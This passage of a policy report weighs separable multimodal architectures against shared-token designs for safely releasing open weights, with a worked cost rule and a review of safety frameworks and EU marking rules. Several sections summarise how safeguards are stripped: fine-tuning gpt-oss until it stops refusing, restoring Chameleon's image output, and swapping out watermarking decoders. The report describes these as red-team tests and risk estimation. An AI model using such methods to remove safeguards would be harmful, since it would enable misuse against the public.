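Deciding in advance which weights do what can also reduce quality, though less obviously. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and compared fixed divisions of labour with the learned routing of a mixture of experts. Giving text and images separate feed-forward networks improved perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. The learned router reached 12.49 and also beat a mixture-of-transformers. It had the highest score of the three approaches on DPG-Bench, the test of long prompts, at 0.63.

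The researchers then examined which experts the router had chosen. Many had specialised in text or in pictures, but nearly the same experts were active when the model described a picture as when it generated one, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. Deleting the image experts would destroy the model's ability to interpret pictures, so the best-performing design in this study was not separable.

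This is the clearest sign that separability itself lowers quality, though the size of the effect remains uncertain. The router could draw on 13.5 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion for each token, so some of its advantage may come from extra capacity. Tong and colleagues also point out that their results apply to training from scratch, and that separate weights have worked well when developers start from a finished language model. The missing experiment would require the router to send images being generated to their own experts, with everything else unchanged.

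Tong and colleagues found a similar loss of quality from using separate image encoders. Using SigLIP 2 for both interpretation and generation gave better text prediction and image generation than using SigLIP 2 for interpretation and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder for generation. However, a developer who uses one encoder for both has to publish it, which makes a withheld decoder easier to replace.

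### Speech

A voice assistant can be a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a language model answers in text, and a text-to-speech program reads the answer aloud. Alibaba's Thinker-Talker design combines the network that writes the answer and the network that voices it in one system. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, merges them further, with one main transformer that listens and speaks at the same time and predicts both the words and the sound of its answer. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) attributes the appeal of models like Moshi to the weaknesses of chains, which respond slowly, pass on recognition errors and have limited access to the speaker's tone.

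*Conversation Coach* (2026) reports the response delays of two versions of a system for rehearsing difficult conversations at work. The version using Nova Sonic 2, Amazon's end-to-end speech model, began to answer after a median of 1.4 seconds. The version that chained Amazon's speech recogniser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's text-to-speech program took 4.2 seconds, even though each program passed on partial results as soon as it could.

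*X-Talk* (2025), on a modular voice system, traces most of a chained system's delay to the wait for the language model's first sentence and then for the sound of that sentence. A Talker doesn't have to wait for a whole sentence. Alibaba gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds before Qwen3-Omni's first sound, and Kyutai gives about 200 milliseconds in practice for Moshi, a single-stream model. These are the developers' own figures, obtained under different conditions, and neither is comparable with the 1.4 seconds of a commercial service. They suggest that a removable speech network can respond almost as quickly as a single-stream model. A chain's long delay comes from how its programs pass work to one another, and a developer can shorten it without merging the weights.

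**Tone of voice.** *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-Omni, whose Thinker-Talker design has a separate speech network, with two chains and with Meta's end-to-end translation model Seamless. For translations out of English, Qwen3-Omni scored highest on an automatic estimate of how natural the speech sounds, with 4.32 against 3.65 for Seamless and 2.66 and 2.41 for the chains. The estimate doesn't check whether the translation keeps the original speaker's mood, and speech can sound natural but have the wrong emotion.

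Chains lose the speaker's mood at the first step, when the recogniser reduces the voice to text. *AzeroS* (2026) reports that chains therefore do poorly on AIR-Bench, which tests whether a system picks up cues such as emotion and speaking style, while end-to-end models do well. However, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with chains built on the same language model and found one speech model, Ultravox, almost indistinguishable from its matching chain. The speech models retained information about tone internally but failed to use it, which the paper attributes to training objectives, not architecture.

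Both papers concern how a model processes audio input. Deleting a Talker leaves the audio encoder in place, so it would not change how well the published model recognizes tone.

**Answer quality.** A chain lets a developer put the best available language model in the middle. In the rehearsal system, four AI judges all preferred the chain for staying in role and for authenticity. The developers caution that this may be due to Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the two systems used different language models. *AzeroS* likewise reports that most end-to-end models clearly trail chains on VoiceBench, a test of spoken questions, although the AzeroS model nearly matched a system that received the questions as text.

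On the translation benchmark, the ranking changed with the direction of translation and with whether the researchers scored the text or the speech. For translation into English, Qwen3-Omni led on an automatic measure of meaning, with 0.880 against 0.861 and 0.852 for the chains. For translation out of English, one of the chains came closer to the wording of the reference translations, by 57.34 to 51.32. But that chain fell well behind the other, 0.716 to 0.804, when the researchers scored the meaning of the spoken output.

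None of these comparisons tests the same language model in a chain, a Thinker-Talker system and a single-stream model, so no one can tell how much of a difference in answer quality comes from the design. Little in the evidence suggests that a removable Talker harms the answers, because the Thinker writes them on its own.

Moshi's main transformer handles both language and speech. A developer could withhold the decoder that turns its codes into sound, but the release would still include the weights that compose the speech, just as Chameleon's still included the weights that compose pictures. By the developers' own figures, combining the two jobs makes Moshi only a few hundredths of a second faster than Qwen3-Omni, which separates them.

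## Whether release safety should influence the choice of architecture

In most published comparisons, making image or speech output separable reduces quality only slightly, although the best learned division of labour was not separable. Before training begins, a developer has to decide whether the ability to withhold an output is worth even a small loss of quality.

### Keeping the choice open

After training, a developer can't make a shared-token model separable without retraining much of it. The decision about publishing weights often comes months later, and companies change their minds. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta had previously released downloadable models, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In August, it announced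 that it would publish the weights of version 1.2 (Fortune, 2026), and it did so in October. In between, it launched version 1.3 without saying whether it would publish those weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A team designing a model in 2025 could not have known which of these policies would apply when the model was finished. If separate weights generate the images, the company can hold those back, publish the rest, and publish image generation later if the danger looks small. It can't publish image generation first and withdraw it later, because nobody can recall weights that other people have copied. A company with a shared-token model has to either publish image generation, suppressed or not, or publish nothing.

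Being able to decide later, with better information, has what economists call option value. This value is highest for a developer who expects to publish a model but doesn't yet know which abilities will look dangerous, and close to zero for one who has already decided. Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have publicly argued for a separable architecture on these grounds, though Meta's conduct comes closest to following this reasoning. In 2024 it wanted to publish Chameleon without image output but could only suppress that ability, not remove it. In 2026 Axios reported that Meta planned to keep some pieces of its new models proprietary, which is possible only if those pieces can be separated from the rest.

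### Substitutes for the withheld part

The main objection to choosing a separable architecture for release safety is that withholding output stops hardly anyone. Mao and colleagues trained an image generator for roughly $20,000, and anyone can download FLUX 3 Image Klein. A developer who accepts lower quality for the sake of separability may therefore gain little safety.

OpenAI used a similar argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that a developer can do little about misuse after publishing weights. It therefore puts more emphasis than earlier OpenAI releases did on differential harm, meaning what a model adds to the abilities malicious people already have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) applies this to biology, reporting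 that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The same reasoning applies easily to still images, because strong open image generators exist.

Wallace and colleagues also give the best reply. They warn developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases can make open models dangerous even if no single release makes a large difference. If each release were 5% more useful for some harm than the best open model before it, usefulness for that harm would almost double after 14 releases, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

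This reply is weaker for still images, because open models can already produce most of the pictures that worry developers, and stronger for kinds of output where open models are clearly less capable than closed ones.

Substitutes also aren't equally available to everyone. Some people who would never look for a separate photo-editing program might misuse one built into a popular model. Withholding the feature prevents that misuse only until someone packages a replacement, as the Anole group did when it published repaired Chameleon weights. Nobody appears to have measured how many would-be abusers withholding deters.

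### What legitimate users lose

Withholding speech output also affects blind people who want a private assistant that talks, and withholding image output affects teachers who want diagrams without sending pupils' work to a company. Zuckerberg, a prominent opponent of restricting open models, argued in August 2026 that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying it would be "a mistake to restrict" the open-source ecosystem. He was defending open models in general, not any particular type of output, and both models Meta opened that year return only text.

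The complaint is about the developer's later decision to withhold a part. A separable design doesn't itself take anything away from these users, since the developer can still publish every part.

Deciding whether to withhold an output is hard because legitimate and malicious users often have access to the same substitutes. If a free text-to-speech program serves a blind user well, it probably serves a scammer too, so withholding speech has little effect on either. If neither has a good substitute, withholding prevents more harm but also takes more away from legitimate users. It works best when the two groups need different things. Someone who wants answers read aloud can use a stock voice, while a person impersonating a relative needs to copy a particular one, so withholding only the encoder that captures voices would mostly affect impersonators.

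### Safeguards in removable parts

Downloaders can take a separable model apart as easily as its developer can. If the developer builds an invisible watermark into the image decoder, or adds a safety filter as a module beside the backbone, a downloader can replace that part without harming the rest. The developer of a shared-token model could instead train the safeguard into weights that also write text, so that a clumsy attempt to remove it would damage the model. Choosing a separable architecture in order to withhold some outputs might therefore weaken the safeguards on whatever the developer does publish.

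However, the developer deletes an ability before releasing the model, while a safeguard has to withstand users who try to remove it. Safeguards in open-weight models have held up poorly. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was close to zero, and it kept its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Chern and colleagues restored Chameleon's image output by changing about 0.5% of its parameters.

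The objection therefore matters most to a developer who expects to publish the image generator anyway. Separability gives that developer little benefit, and it can make a watermark easier to remove.

Wallace and colleagues expect that safe releases of more capable models will need new techniques, such as methods that stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. If such methods became reliable for image generation, a developer could suppress it inside a shared-token model and would have much less reason to choose a separable architecture.

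### A worked decision

These considerations fit into a simple rule. A developer should choose the separable design if

C < p × r × L

Let C be the quality lost by using the separable design, p the chance that the developer will later want to withhold the output, L the harm that releasing the output would do, and r the share of that harm that withholding would prevent. C and L have to be in the same unit.

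As an invented example, suppose a company estimates that C is $2 million, L is $50 million, and p is 0.3. The result then depends on r.

| Share of harm prevented (r) | p × r × L | Better design when C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.5 | Separable |
| 0.14 | 2.1 | Separable, by a narrow margin |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | Shared |

The break-even point is r = C / (p × L) = 2 / 15, or about 0.13. If outsiders can replace the missing part so easily that withholding prevents only 5% of the harm, the company should take the better model, even though the harm is as large as before. A low r should also reduce p, because a company that expects withholding to achieve little is less likely to want to withhold anything.

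The value of r falls as substitutes appear. Suppose withholding prevents 60% of the harm for the first six months, until someone publishes an equivalent generator, and 5% for the remaining two and a half years that people use the model. Over the three years, r averages (0.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.05) / 3, or about 0.14, the value in the middle row of the table. Withholding a part that looks irreplaceable on the day of release may therefore barely justify the separable design.

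L has to include harm that people could have done with another generator, because r already accounts for substitutes. A company that counts only the additional harm in L and also uses a low r discounts for substitutes twice.

The rule also assumes that a company with a shared-token model would publish it with image output fully working, but the company could instead suppress the output or keep the model closed. Suppose the unmitigated harm is 50, suppression prevents 10% of it, withholding a separate part prevents 50%, and publishing the text model is worth 30. With the shared design, publishing a suppressed model leaves harm of 45, while staying closed gives up only 30, so the company stays closed. With the separable design, it can publish the text model and accept harm of 25. Separability therefore reduces the loss by 5, and with a 0.3 chance that the company needs it, the expected gain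 is 1.5. That is less than its cost of 2, so the shared design is now the better choice even though r is 0.5.

If publishing the text model were worth 100, the company would publish the shared model with image output suppressed and accept harm of 45. Separability would then save 20, for an expected gain of 6. The separable design is therefore worth most to organisations that would lose a great deal by staying closed, such as a public project that exists to publish its models.

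A developer may not need any of these estimates. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the layout with separate weights for image generation matched or beat the fully shared layout at both interpreting and generating images. If that held at full scale, C would be zero or negative, and the separable design would be the better choice even if the developer never withheld any output.

### Other ways to publish a model without image output

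A developer can also avoid the problem without making its main model separable.

| Approach | What the public can download | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Nothing | Nobody outside can run, inspect or adapt the model |
| Distilled model that outputs only text | A second model, often smaller | Another training run and usually some lost ability |
| Shared model trained only to read images | The whole model | The developer needs a different model to generate images |
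| Separable model with the output part removed | Everything except that part | Possible loss of quality and extra weights to store |

Hosted access keeps filters, account bans and watermarks under the developer's control, but how well it protects people depends on the developer's policy. When Meta launched Muse Image in July 2026, it let people use AI to edit photos that others had posted on public Instagram accounts, without requiring explicit permission. Fortune (2026) reported outrage among Instagram users. A host can at least change such a feature after launch, but a developer can't do so once it has published the weights.

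Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one. If the new model learns only from the existing model's text, it gets no training in generating images, whatever the existing model's architecture. A developer could therefore build the best shared-token model it can, keep it closed, and publish a text-only imitation. This weakens the case for letting release safety determine the design of the main model.

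Meta's Muse Glimmer is an example of a distilled release, although Meta has not presented it as a way to avoid publishing image generation. According to ICT Business, Meta distilled it from Muse Spark 1.2. Meta published that far larger model two months later, so the distilled model alone evidently did not meet all of Meta's aims.

**Training a shared model only to read images** is the simplest approach for a developer who has no use for image output. The Apertus team did this only after a first stage that included image prediction, and its results suggest that skipping that stage might slightly reduce quality.

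None of the three approaches that publish weights prevents an outsider from adding image output later. For example, Pan and colleagues attached a diffusion model to Qwen2.5-VL, which had never generated an image. But distilling a model or training it only to read ensures that the published weights contain no disabled image generator that someone could repair, unless the developer includes a stage like the first one in Apertus.

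### What developers' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which risks they test for and when they would hold a model back. The version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* announced in April 2026 focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. It covers a harm only if the harm is plausible, catastrophic in scale, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI.

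Sexual images of a real person can ruin that person's life, but they would not meet the scale criterion. They would probably not be net new either, since people can make them with dedicated image generators. Meta says that some serious harms fall outside the four criteria and that it handles them through other safety processes.

Speech output is more relevant to fraud. One of Meta's scenarios is a large increase in scams, including impersonation, that causes significant financial loss. Its examples of the abilities involved are moving money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of fake profiles. A model that only writes text and operates software could have both abilities, so removing its speech output would not rule out this scenario.

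Output types matter at two points in the framework. Early in a project, Meta records the planned kind of release, including open release, and the types of input and output the model will support. It uses this information to find comparable models for judging risk, not to choose an architecture. Later, adding a new type of input or output to a released model can require a new safety report if the change materially increases abilities in the areas the framework covers.

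By October, Meta was using a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, whose details may differ from the April version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar emphasis. Wallace and colleagues list its tracked risks as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI handles harmful pictures through the safeguards around its hosted image models. Under either company's approach, a team could satisfy the tests for severe risk without considering whether image output is separable, because most of the harms that motivate withholding it fall outside those tests.

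### EU rules on marking synthetic media

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

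An open licence doesn't exempt a system from the duty to mark its output, but publishing weights alone usually doesn't create that duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish a complete system, such as an image-generating app, from a model or component that someone else would build into one. The developer of an open-source app has to mark its output. A developer who publishes only a model doesn't have to, although the Commission encourages marking at that level too. A company that builds a product on the model and sells it under its own name becomes the provider and has to do the marking. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

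The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how to comply. It asks companies that sign it to mark images, sound and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A company can add the watermark after generation or have the model produce it during generation. The code encourages but does not require model developers to choose the second method, so that companies using their models can comply more easily.

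JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reported that an earlier draft of the code went further, suggesting that developers of open models encode marks in the weights during training. The final code requires signatories to prohibit people from tampering with metadata marks, but as a concession to open licences, it lets developers of open-source models just mention this as good practice in the documentation.

These rules give a developer little reason to prefer either architecture. A developer who publishes only weights has no marking duty in either case. Withholding image output would spare a company building on the model from marking pictures, but the company would still have to mark text. If the developer follows the encouragement to watermark, a separate decoder is the most convenient place to do it because every picture passes through it, but it is also the part that a downloader can most easily replace.

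### Retraining a model before release

A developer can estimate r, the share of harm that withholding would prevent, by trying to defeat its own restrictions before anyone else does. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, although it tested dangerous knowledge and skills, not image or speech output. OpenAI argues in its model card that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify them. Meta similarly commits in its April framework to train a model in the dangerous subject before publishing weights, to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities.

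Wallace and colleagues call their procedure malicious fine-tuning. They imagined attackers with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss as such attackers might, using OpenAI's own training tools.

OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, some from public collections and some from OpenAI's own. They also had another model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

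Retraining made a large difference in biology. On a test of written questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model passed the benchmark set by human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold.

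Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking ability. It failed every task in a set of simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints, and most of its mistakes came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, not from a lack of specialist knowledge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the high-risk level in either area, and the results contributed to the decision to publish it.

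Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how far ahead gpt-oss was. They also acknowledge that their training dataset was small and that better tools might have drawn out more ability. Published weights stay available while training methods improve, so a test like this can't show what attackers will achieve a few years later.

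A developer could run a similar test on image output, but should assume a different attacker. A group with a million dollars could train Mao and colleagues' generator about 50 times, so the test would almost certainly end with a working replacement. One capable group could cause a disaster with biological weapons, whereas abuse of images and voices mostly comes from many people with little money or skill, who depend on tools that others have packaged for them.

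Tests with small budgets would therefore be more informative. One team could have a day to combine the published files with free software, without any training, and another could have a few hundred dollars to spend on computing. If the first team produced pictures as good as those from the withheld part, r would be close to zero. If the second team failed, r might be high enough to justify the separable design, at least until someone with more resources published a replacement.

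OpenAI ran its test on a nearly finished model, too late for the results to influence the architecture. A developer who wants them to affect the design could first train small versions of both layouts, as Wu and colleagues did, and compare their scores to estimate C. The developer could then withhold image generation from one prototype, suppress it in the other, and give both to the teams trying to restore it. Restoration might look less effective on the prototypes than it would be at full size, since the Anole group's procedure produced better pictures with the larger Chameleon than with the smaller one.
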